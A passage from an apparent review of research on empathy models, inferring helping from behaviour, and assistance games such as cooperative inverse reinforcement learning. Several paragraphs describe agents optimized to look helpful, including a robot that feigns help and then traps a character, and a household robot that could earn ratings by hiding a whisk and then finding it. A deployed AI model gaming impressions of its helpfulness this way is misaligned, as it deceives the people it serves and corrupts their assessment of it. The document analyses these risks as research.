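*Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* describes a network that reproduces another agent's "artificial pain" in the observer while keeping track of whose pain it is. Without this distinction, the observer might try to treat itself instead of the other agent.

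Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, use active inference to describe Buddhist compassion, which they want to extend to all beings. They propose that an agent treat others' suffering as an error in its own predictions and give signs of distress high precision, meaning that it trusts those signs strongly. With *h* for others' wellbeing, they build the agent's free energy from this model:

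p(observations | own state, *h*, precision) × p(own state, *h* | plan) × p(plan)

Raising the precision makes the agent better at noticing distress, but doesn't make it want to relieve that distress. An agent can also lower its free energy by correctly believing that someone is suffering. For the agent to help, its designer has to give one of the other two factors an expectation that others will be well, and keep the agent from giving up that expectation when it sees that they aren't. Laukkonen and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration. In their experiment, they instead prompted the language model GPT-4o to reflect on contemplative principles, which improved its results on a safety benchmark.

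Laukkonen and colleagues also warn against "dumb compassion", the urge to help without understanding what causes the distress. The agents that passed food without seeing their partner's energy are a mild example. The researchers also want care to operate over long periods, because some distress serves a later good, as in raising a child.

### Unsurprised and miserable

Lowering a person's free energy benefits her only if free energy tracks how well her life is going. *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity* (Ho, Nakamura and Swain, 2023) treats stress as the result of too much free energy. This is plausible for some kinds of stress, such as the stress of living with someone whose moods are unpredictable.

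But a person can be miserable without being surprised. Suppose the woman has spent 95% of her evenings alone and expects to be alone tonight. Another evening alone would carry 0.07 bits of surprise, while a visit from a friend would carry 4.3. If the robot minimized her surprise in this sense, it would not invite the friend.

Defenders of active inference can answer that the woman's preferences are different from her learned expectations. Yoshida and Man's agents have a fixed preference for high energy, so hunger remains undesirable however often it happens. If the woman's preferences assign company a probability of 90%, an evening alone has a surprisal of 3.3 bits under those preferences, even if it has become routine.

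That answer works, but all the information about her wellbeing then comes from her preferences, and someone has to find out what they are. If they adapt to her circumstances, the robot could also improve her score by lowering her hopes. Once she "prefers" company on only 5% of evenings, the penalty for being alone is 0.07 bits again, though her life is no better. Ho and colleagues note that free energy depends more on a person's beliefs and expectations than on the outside world.

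The uncertainty term has a similar problem. It penalises a film whose ending she doesn't know relative to one she has seen many times, although she might enjoy the new one more.

### Giving to someone who gives nothing back

Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose λ was 0.6 with a selfish one. The caring agent cooperated in almost every round and earned about 0 points per round, while the selfish agent defected and earned about 5. Better prediction did not protect the caring agent, which kept cooperating with a partner that always defected even though it forecast the defections almost perfectly.

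Cooperating with a defector was the right choice by the agent's own score, because it is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, while defecting is worth 1. It also earns the pair 5 points in total, instead of the 2 they would get if both defected. Exploitation is a problem if the caring agent needs points for something else, or if agents that earn more also reproduce more.

One remedy is to lower λ when the partner does not seem to care. Albarracin and colleagues proposed this but did not implement it in these experiments. The robots in Matsumura and colleagues' work already behaved less socially when surrounded by selfish robots.

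Ho and colleagues recommend tit-for-tat with forgiveness, which starts by cooperating and answers defection with defection, but occasionally forgives one. Without forgiveness, a single mistake can leave two tit-for-tat players taking turns exploiting each other, and they average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Pairs of agents with a high λ avoid this because they quickly return to cooperation after an accidental defection. Tit-for-tat with forgiveness gets most of the same benefit without cooperating indefinitely with a defector.

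Ho and colleagues describe compassion as a commitment to the best strategies, "even if assessed for one's own sake only". On that account, a selfish agent that planned far enough ahead could behave like a compassionate one, but its kindness would end when the other agent had nothing left to offer.

### When concern survives selection

Exploitation raises the question of how concern for others could have evolved at all. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study a game in which each of two players chooses an amount of effort:

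payoff = own effort × (κ × other's effort + *m* − own effort)

If κ is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two neighbouring market stalls draw customers for each other. A player maximizes its own payoff plus α times the other's, so α is another name for *w*. Evolution, however, selects players by their own payoff alone. If the players know each other's α and respond to it rationally, earlier work showed that the only evolutionarily stable value is

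α = κ/(2 − κ)

With κ = 0.5 and *m* = 1, that is one third. The table shows what a player earns at three levels of concern.

| Player's α | Against a selfish partner | Against a partner at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| 1/3 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.450 |

The player with an α of one third does best in both columns, although a selfish partner gains more from this player's concern than the player does. The partner knows that the player will work harder, which makes the partner's own effort more productive, so the partner works harder too. A player with an α of 1 gives away more than it gets back.

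A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't offer this benefit. A selfish partner gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the caring agent does, so it has no reason to cooperate in return. Visible concern can therefore make up for what the caring agent gives up only if it changes the other player's best choice.

Even in the effort game, the result depends on which strategies are available for selection. DiGiovanni and colleagues add players that put in a fixed amount of effort and ignore everyone's preferences. In a population where everyone's α is one third, a player that always puts in 0.75 does just as well as the others, so selection doesn't remove it. If working out a rational response lowers a player's fitness at all, the only stable strategy is to always put in two thirds, the selfish amount.

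Concern becomes stable again when players face several games and each habit carries a penalty. A player with one general level of concern can then do better than a player that learns a new fixed action for each game. In simulations with two games, DiGiovanni and colleagues had to make the penalty for each extra habit at least 100 times the penalty for rational calculation to get this result reliably. They admit that the ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops its general way of deciding once, whereas it incurs the penalty for habits again in each new situation.

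The same process can select for spite. When κ is negative, each player's effort harms the other, and the stable α is negative too. Simulated populations that played equal shares of games at κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5 ended up mildly altruistic. When the effects on others were weak in both games, the populations ended up with almost no altruism or spite.

The model also assumes that players can see each other's true preferences, although DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that players often have reasons to fake them. In the example above, a selfish player that convinced its partner that its α was one third would earn 0.473, compared with 0.469 if its α really were one third.

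## How observers tell helping from hindering

People can't see how much weight another agent puts on them, so they have to infer it from what that agent does. Developmental psychologists have studied how early in life this begins. In a 2007 experiment, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a wooden circle with large plastic eyes that tried to climb a hill. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) describes the scene in detail. The climber gets a third of the way up the steep part and slides back, then gets two thirds of the way up and slides back again. On its third attempt, either a helper pushes it to the top from below or a hinderer stops it. The climber's eyes point uphill throughout, which matters because a push uphill helps only a climber that wants to reach the top.

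Most of the 6- and 10-month-olds then chose the helper over the hinderer. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) proposed that they were reacting to conspicuous events in the display rather than to anyone's intentions. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a much larger study, has since cast doubt on the preference itself. In that study, 37 laboratories ran the hill experiment and analysed the choices of 567 babies. Among those who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49.34% preferred the helper. The rest saw characters push an inanimate object, and 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

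A baby might still notice the difference without caring about it. The evidence is better for older children. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) concludes that by preschool age, children take helping to mean making another agent better off. For example, the children pointed to the agent that had reduced the other's effort as the one that helped.

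### Running a model of helping backwards

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, put this idea into a formula. Their model has two agents in a maze, called Small and Large. Small wants to reach a flower or a tree. Large may want one of these for itself, or it may have a social goal, in which case its reward is

R(Large) = ρ × expected R(Small) − cost of Large's own action

Here ρ corresponds to *w*, the weight on the other agent. Large is a helper if ρ is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. Pushing isn't part of the formula, so Large can also help by moving a boulder or stepping aside.

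An observer who assumes that Large is noisily rational can use Bayes' rule to infer its goal. Suppose Small is one step from the flower, which is worth 1 to it, and its moves fail 40% of the time. A push puts it on the flower for certain, and a block keeps it off. Moving costs Large 1 and staying still costs 0.1. With β = 2, and counting only the next step, the model gives these values and probabilities:

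| Large's action | Value if ρ = 3 | Value if ρ = −3 | Chance for a helper | Chance for a hinderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 2 | −4 | 64% | 0.2% |
| Stay still | 1.7 | −1.9 | 35% | 14% |
| Block | −1 | −1 | 0.2% | 86% |

If the observer starts out thinking that the agent is equally likely to be a helper or a hinderer, a push raises the probability of a helper to 99.7%. Staying still also raises it, but only to 71%, because a hinderer would probably have got in the way.

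Ullman and colleagues tested the model on 20 adults, who watched 24 short animations. Each animation was shown in full and in three shorter versions that stopped before the end, which made 96 clips. After each clip, the viewers said whether Large wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering Small. In one animation, Large wandered over both objects before stepping down to block Small's path. In another, it moved a boulder out of the way and then pushed Small onto the flower.

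For comparison, the researchers built a second model that used ten visual cues, such as how far Large had just moved and how close it was to Small. The table shows how well each model's probabilities correlated with the viewers' judgments.

| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

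The cues were enough to identify which object Large wanted, but they often left helping and hindering about equally likely when viewers were sure which one they were seeing. This is fairly strong evidence for inverse planning, because the researchers had fitted the cue model directly to the viewers' judgments. The cue model also generalized poorly. When the researchers fitted it to animations without a boulder and tested it on animations with one, its correlation with the viewers' judgments was only 0.42.

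In one animation, Small was about to walk through the doorway towards the flower when Large came up from behind, pushed it one step forward and left for the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence that Large was helping, but it was not strong evidence under the inverse planning model, because Small was so close to its goal that a helper could have saved effort by staying put.

### Meaning to help and making a difference

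An observer can correctly recognize that someone is trying to help even when the help achieves nothing. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, give the example of a child who wants to help with the grocery shopping but slows everyone down. They argue that to decide whether someone helped, an observer must also make a counterfactual judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

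Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants dinner on the table by half past nine, and she manages it. The household robot spent the evening handing her utensils that were already within reach. If she would have finished on time on 95 out of 100 such evenings without it, there is only a 5% chance that the robot made the difference, though it clearly meant to help. On another evening, she falls asleep at the table, and a neighbour bangs on the wall to annoy her. The noise wakes her just before the soufflé burns, so the neighbour saves the dinner without intending to help.

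Wu and colleagues estimate the difference by simulation. In their animations, a red agent has limited time to reach a star, and a blue agent can move boxes into or out of its way. The program takes blue out of the scene and runs red many times. In each run, red repeats some of the steps it really took, then finds its own way with some random error. The share of runs that end differently from the original is the estimate of blue's effect. The researchers then predict how responsible people will hold blue for the outcome:

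responsibility = constant + *b*₁ × intention + *b*₂ × difference made

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 animations. Separate groups of 50 rated blue's intention, its effort, its responsibility, and whether red would have succeeded without blue. The formula's predictions correlated with the responsibility ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the counterfactual alone. Most of the fit came from intention, but adding the counterfactual improved it.

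The second experiment used more sophisticated agents. Red tried to guess what blue was trying to do, and blue could exploit this by pretending to help. In one animation, blue picked up a box as if to clear the path but left it where it was, so red had to turn back and ran out of time. Viewers generally recognized the pretense. The counterfactual alone did slightly better (0.86) than intention alone (0.83), and the two together reached 0.92.

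The fitted weights imply quite different ratings in the two experiments. The table shows these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for cases where red reaches the star.

| Blue's apparent intention | Did red need blue? | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help | Yes | 97 | 98 |
| To help | No | 72 | 43 |
| Unclear | Yes | 62 | 79 |
| To hinder | Yes | 28 | 60 |

An agent that obviously meant well but made no difference would get more credit in the first experiment than one that was essential but whose intentions were unclear, and less credit in the second. People also differed from one another, and the combined formula best described only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the second experiment. Wu and colleagues also asked how responsible blue was, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it had helped, since someone might say the robot helped with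 dinner without holding it responsible for the meal.

A third experiment also asked about red's responsibility. Red and blue met twice, and red failed the second time, either because it ignored help that had worked before or because blue obstructed it again in the same way. People who saw both meetings rated red's responsibility at 73 on average, compared with 44 among those who saw only the second. Those who saw both also blamed blue somewhat less, even though blue had done the same thing. Wu and colleagues relate this to victim blaming, in which people fault victims for not knowing better.

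Whether an agent helped also depends on which alternative the observer imagines. If two robots each hold open one of a kitchen's two doors for someone, removing either robot still leaves the other door open, so neither counts as helping under a test that removes one robot at a time. Wu and colleagues do not settle how people choose among the alternatives, which could include a different person in the same role or the same person acting differently.

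### Judging care by what someone gives up

People want to know how much someone cares about them. *Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) studies how they estimate this from very little evidence. The paper calls the weight a person puts on someone else's welfare a welfare-tradeoff ratio. It is the same *w* that experimenters fit to people's choices in dictator games.

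Participants imagined an acquaintance who could either take some money or let the participant have a different amount. Taking the money is better for the acquaintance unless

*w* > money given up / money the participant gets

Each participant saw two choices by each of ten imaginary partners and predicted five more. The researchers compared these predictions with those of an ideal observer, a program that updates its estimate of *w* by Bayes' rule. The program's initial estimates were centred on 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 1. The researchers derived these values from what participants expected of acquaintances they knew nothing about.

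Partner A gave up $29 so that the participant could have $29, which implies that the weight *w* is above 1. Partner E gave up $5 so that the participant could have $35, which implies only that *w* is above about 0.14. Each partner's other choice was less informative. After both choices, the ideal observer's estimate was 1.53 for A and 1.04 for E, though each had given up a net $14 (A's $29 was partly offset by its other choice, which avoided a loss). E's estimate is still high because weights well above 1 were plausible under the ideal observer's prior, and neither of E's choices ruled them out.

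Across the 50 predictions, the average human answer correlated with the program's at 0.98 in an online sample and 0.99 among students. Participants also predicted different behaviour from partners who had delivered the same total amount of money, so they can't have based their predictions on that amount alone.

Participants' anger also followed the inferred weight. One selfish partner took $50 when the participant could have had $29, while another took $1 when the participant could have had $35. Over two choices, each partner gained a total of $60 and withheld $35, but people were angrier with partners who had refused to make a tiny sacrifice. Gratitude depended mostly on whether the partner had given at all, but many ratings were at the top of the scale, which would have hidden smaller differences. The money was imaginary, and participants knew the partners were computer-generated.

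Outside such games, people often don't know what a giver can afford. Horner, Btesh and colleagues (2026), in *When giving more makes you look worse*, told participants that a raffle decided whether a giver had $20 or $100. When the 129 participants couldn't see which amount the giver had, they rated someone who gave them $25 as caring less about them than someone who gave $20.

This is a sensible inference. In a simple version of the researchers' model, where the value of money grows with its logarithm, a giver's *w* is the amount given divided by the amount kept. Someone who gives $25 must have had $100, so *w* is 25/75, or 0.33. Someone who gives $20 may have had $100, which makes *w* 0.25, or may have had only $20 and given it all. If the observer considers these equally likely and treats giving everything as a *w* of 1, the average is about 0.63. Horner and colleagues note that the dip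 depends on having only two possible levels of wealth, so it may be rarer in everyday life. But they point out that someone who wanted only to look generous would sometimes do better by giving less.

### Acting for the observer

People seem to take account of what others will infer. *Taking others for granted* (Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, 2025) adds a third term to the weighted sum of two payoffs. This term rewards an agent for bringing the other person's belief about how much the agent cares closer to what the agent wants them to believe. Once the other person believes this, another favour adds little to the term.

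In one experiment, 98 people imagined they were on the way to a work meeting and chose whether to deliver an item for a character, though the detour would make them late. They delivered it 77% of the time when the character distrusted them, but only 50% of the time when it already trusted them. They also delivered less often when the character was unlikely to change its mind.

An observer can sometimes tell whether someone cares about being seen to help by comparing what they do in public and in private. In Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg's *Action understanding with presentational goals* (2026), a character and a companion want the same apple. The character takes it when nobody else is there, but leaves it for the companion when a third character is watching. To match people's judgments of how much such characters cared about being seen, the researchers had to add a simple rule to their model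 that anyone who changes their behaviour when watched cares what the watcher thinks.

In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) used Ullman and colleagues' model of an observer to search for the actions that would make the observer most confident that it was seeing a helper. Their animations show a robot and a walking cube of cheese in a kitchen. When the robot simply planned to help the cheese, viewers said it was helping in only 6% of their answers, because it often had nothing to do and stood aside. When the program chose the robot's actions for their effect on the observer, viewers said it was helping in 73% of their answers.

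Chandra and colleagues were designing a tool for animators, and their program could also choose where the characters started and whether the cheese's steps succeeded. A real robot has less control over the scene. But the score they maximized rewarded the observer's belief that the robot was helping, and it had other terms to keep the characters' behaviour rational and the cheese's rate of failed steps plausible. It didn't include how well the cheese would have done without the robot. They also used the method to make a robot that seems to help for the first half of the story and then traps the cheese against a wall.

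A machine that learns from people's impressions of its helpfulness has the same incentive. The household robot could get good ratings by handing the woman a whisk she was already reaching for, much as Large got credit for its unnecessary push. It might get less credit for noticing that the oven was broken and having it fixed before she came home. Using the weights from Wu and colleagues' first experiment, the obvious but useless help would score 72, while the essential help with no clear intention would score 62.

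The robot's designer could instead measure the difference it makes by comparing evenings when it is there with similar evenings when it isn't. This would reveal that the robot caused the problem it solved, but only if the comparison covers the whole evening. If the robot hides the whisk at six and finds it for her at nine, a comparison that removes the robot only from nine onwards makes it look as if she needed its help, when she would have had the whisk all along if the robot had been absent from six.

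## Assistants that infer a person's goal and act on it

Viewers in Ullman and colleagues' experiment judged help that someone else gave. An assistant has to make the same kind of inference during the task, and then decide whether it knows enough to step in.

Suppose the woman comes into the kitchen to make either tea or soup, and the household robot gives each a 50% chance. She fills the kettle, which is twice as likely if tea is her goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tea rises to 67%. A second action that is also twice as likely if she wants tea raises it to 80%.

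The robot could now lay out the tea things. If she wants tea, this gains her 4 points. If she wants soup, it clutters the counter and costs her 10. With *p* as the probability of tea, the expected gain is

4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 10

At 67% this is −0.67, so the robot should wait. At 80% it is 1.2, so it should act. Acting and waiting are equally good at about 71%.

Waiting also reduces the value of helping, because she continues the job herself. If the help is worth only 2 by the time the robot reaches 80% confidence, the expected gain is −0.4, and the robot should not help.

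### A game in which only one player knows the goal

In the example, the robot scores its actions by her gains and losses. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this the definition of a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and at each step both receive the same reward:

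R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)

Here θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior over it. The best pair of policies earns the most discounted reward on average.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

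Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot sees her make two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while if it sees her make one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, because she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. One of each is her best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

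Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration also visited the other good area. They tested 500 random sets of preferences for each number of features, and robots did better after the teaching demonstrations. Robots learned best when they assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. If a robot assumes the person chooses perfectly, many different preferences would lead to the same path, so it can't distinguish them.

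Solving the whole game is much harder than these examples suggest, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Most later systems approximate the solution.

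### Putting actions and words together

People also tell an assistant what they want, though often vaguely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that interprets a person's words in light of her actions, and vice versa. It assumes that she has a joint plan for herself and the assistant, follows her own part, and sometimes mentions some of the assistant's part.

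For every possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan, treating the pair as noisily rational. After each step it updates the probability of the goal:

new probability ∝ old probability × P(her action | plan) × P(her words | plan)

To get the last factor, the program runs the plan forward and lists the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. It considers the short commands she might have formed from that list. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to phrase each command as she did.

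Suppose the robot assigns a 67% probability to tea and 33% to soup when she asks it to "get the pot". If she would say this 20% of the time when making tea and 60% of the time when making soup, the probability of soup rises to 60%. The robot then picks the action that leaves the fewest expected steps of work. Say that fetching the saucepan leaves 10 steps for soup and 16 for tea, since she can boil water in it, while fetching the teapot leaves 20 for soup and 8 for tea. The expected number of steps is 12.4 with the saucepan and 15.2 with the teapot, so the robot brings the saucepan.

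Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and asks a robot for help with the keys or doors. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In another, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both gems the person might want. The researchers also gave 100 people 15 puzzles each and asked them what the person's goal was and how the robot should help.

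| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Plan length compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, most efficient version | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

Guessing at random among four gems would give 0.25, so actions alone revealed little. No method could reach 1, because the goal is ambiguous in some puzzles. CLIPS's ratings of the possible goals had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human ratings. In 25 problems set in a simulated home, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone.

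These results show that combining the two sources works when neither is enough alone, a situation the researchers designed many of the problems to create. They are weaker evidence about real households, because the person in the efficiency tests was a program that followed a joint plan, just as CLIPS assumes. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, saw only the last frame of each animation, so its poor result doesn't show how well current models would do.

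CLIPS also needs a list of every goal in advance, and it never asks questions. It chooses each action as if its uncertainty would disappear immediately afterwards, so it places no value on gathering more information. The cooking robot that Ghose and colleagues built does ask questions, and it chooses them by how much it expects to learn.

### Reading one's own inaction as evidence

An assistant that reasons about a joint plan can easily treat its own past behaviour as evidence of what the person wants, a mistake that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found in earlier work. An outside observer watching two people cooperate should learn from what both of them do, but an assistant that applies the same formula to itself makes this mistake.

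Suppose the robot is 80% sure that she is making tea but has stood still so far. Her plan for tea has the robot fetching milk by now, so under that plan the chance that it would stand still was only 10%. Under her plan for soup, she does everything herself, and the chance was 90%. If the robot counts its own stillness as evidence, the probability of tea falls from 80% to 31%. It concludes that she probably doesn't need help and keeps standing still. After another such step, the probability is below 5%.

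She has done nothing in the meantime to suggest soup. The robot stood still because it was unsure, which is not evidence about her. CLIPS therefore updates only on the person's actions and words. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, it conditions on **do**(robot's actions), meaning that it treats those actions as interventions from outside the model and infers nothing about their causes.

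### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that isn't sure between tea and soup can still boil water, which she needs for both. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built an assistant that looks for steps of this kind. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. When she does something that a prediction didn't include, the assistant drops that guess. It then scores each small step it could take:

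value = *p* × steps saved − robot's own steps − 5 × extra disturbance to the home

Here *p* is the share of the remaining guesses in which the step is needed. If laying out the tea things saves her 14 steps, takes the robot 5 and counts as one disturbance, the value is 14*p* − 10, as in the first example. Boiling water might save her 13 steps for the same effort and disturbance, but it is needed in every guess, so *p* is 1 and the value is 3 from the start. The robot should boil the water first unless it is already more than 93% sure that her goal is tea.

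Puig and colleagues tested this in simulated apartments, on chores such as setting a table or filling a dishwasher, with 661 possible goals. When the assistant had inferred that someone needed plates but not which table they were for, it handed the person the plates instead of guessing. It also put things back once it inferred that they weren't needed, and a version that didn't made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home. The full assistant saved more time than any of the alternatives that also had to infer the goal, and it kept its lead over two of them when 10 people replaced the simulated person.

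Human helpers hold back at first too. In *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 80 pairs played 800 games with coloured blocks. One player had a secret goal, one of 48 possible, and the helper could move a block or pass. Helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns and on about a quarter of all turns. The players with the goals made helping easier by teaching, as the assistance game predicts. Their useful first moves ruled out more of the other goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have.

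Kumar and Steyvers modelled the helpers' caution with a score for passing that depends on the gap between the two likeliest goals:

ln[(1 − gap) / gap]

At 67% for tea and 33% for soup, the gap is about 0.33 and the score is 0.69. At 80% and 20%, the score is −0.41. This helper would also tend to wait after the first step and act after the second, though the formula includes neither the benefit of helping nor the harm from a mistake. Some helpers may have passed for the simpler reason that they didn't know what kinds of goal were possible.

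### More goals than anyone can list

Until recently, assistance games had around ten possible goals, or a few dozen at most. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in Minecraft. The assistant has never seen the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A correct block earns both players 1 point, and a wrong one loses them 1.

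Standard reinforcement learning produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong, and the shared reward made it hard to separate the assistant's successes from the person's. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search program uses both predictions to plan.

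Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. The higher-rated assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the row.

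How well such an assistant works depends on its model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Those that only maximized reward predicted real players badly and built much faster than the players did. The best models combined planning with imitation of recordings, which came from only five people.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train small language models to guess goals quickly from what they see. Nobody has to label the true goals. The model lists several guesses with probabilities, and its training reward is

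average of ln[P(actions | goal) × P(goal)] + entropy of the guesses

The entropy term, measured here with natural logarithms, discourages false certainty. Suppose each of the woman's two steps had a probability of 0.4 under tea and 0.2 under soup. A model that assigns tea a probability of 80% gets a reward of −2.30, while one that assigns it 100% or 50% gets −2.53. The reward is highest at 80%, the probability that Bayes' rule gives. In simulated homes and grid puzzles, the trained models were more accurate and faster than systems that do inverse planning at each step.

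Two other projects change the setup in which an assistant watches a person pursue one fixed goal. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a person and a program jointly control a robot arm. The person's goal can change from moment to moment, and their inputs can override the program's. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* steers the task towards points where the person's next action will reveal the goal. In the kitchen, it might fill the kettle itself so that she goes sooner to the cupboard, where she has to take out either teabags or stock cubes.

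### A guess that the person can't correct

An assistant can also start with a wrong belief about the person's goal and fail to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the person acts perfectly and the robot applies Bayes' rule correctly.

Suppose the woman usually makes soup, so the robot starts at 25% for tea. The only sensible first step for tea is to fill the kettle, while soup can start equally well with the kettle or the chopping board. Filling the kettle is then exactly twice as likely under tea. With a starting belief *b*, the belief in tea becomes

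2*b* / (1 + *b*)

At 25%, this gives at most 40%, however rational the robot assumes she is, so the robot still thinks soup is more likely. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. If the robot starts more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will complete that shape whatever the person does.

Their solution is for the robot to assume that she chooses her steps knowing that it is watching. If she wanted soup, she would go to the chopping board, because that would leave no doubt about her goal. So if she fills the kettle instead, the robot can infer that she wants tea. They prove that in a certain class of tasks, this assumption lets the robot identify the goal after one step, whatever it believed at the start.

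However, the robot now relies on her to teach it. If she wasn't thinking about the robot when she filled the kettle, tea is still only 40% likely, and a robot that is sure of tea will be wrong six times out of ten. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds more to what a person does, which gives her more control over the result. That is an advantage once she knows how the robot will interpret her actions.

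### The same behaviour under opposite wishes

All of these assistants assume that people tend to do what gets them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support this assumption. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour:

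behaviour = planner(R)

The assistant sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would turn that reward function into that behaviour. If the woman makes tea every evening, she may like tea and be good at getting what she likes, she may want nothing at all and make tea out of habit, or she may hate tea and reliably do the opposite of what she wants.

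The noisily rational rule has the same ambiguity. It depends only on the product of β and each action's value, so reversing the sign of both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. She picks the first option 88% of the time whether the values are 3 and 1 with β = 1, or −3 and −1 with β = −1. A robot that accepted the second description would hide the tea, believing that this helped her.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the robot can predict everything she does. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By that standard, the reversed description is about as simple as the sensible one, and the one in which she wants nothing is simpler. Their argument depends on choosing a reasonable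 programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable, but it would be odd for an account of her wishes to depend on that choice.

Assumptions about how people err therefore have to come from something other than observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A designer can give the robot these shared assumptions, which makes the objection less damaging in practice than it looks, although the robot's conclusions about what the person wants will be only as good as the assumptions.

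*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses one such assumption, that people don't plan far enough ahead. Its model of a person searches for a plan for a limited number of steps, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. In one example, a player uses her only key on the first of two doors in front of a blue gem and can no longer reach the gem. The program still infers that she wanted it.

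A model that places the noise in actions instead of planning handles mistakes less well. When a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, it kept favouring the wrong gem because it treated turning back as a random slip. Across ten paths, six of them roundabout or failed, the planning model's inferences correlated with those of eight people at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-action model. The planning model also did fairly well with real players, although it hadn't been fitted to their planning. Three quarters of the way through their games, the goal it rated most likely was correct 79% of the time in the gem puzzles and 73% in a word-building task.

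This only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann. It shows that one assumption about error matches how people judge one another in games where the researchers had already listed three to twenty possible goals. It doesn't cover other kinds of error, such as false beliefs or giving in to temptation.

### Goals that a person regrets

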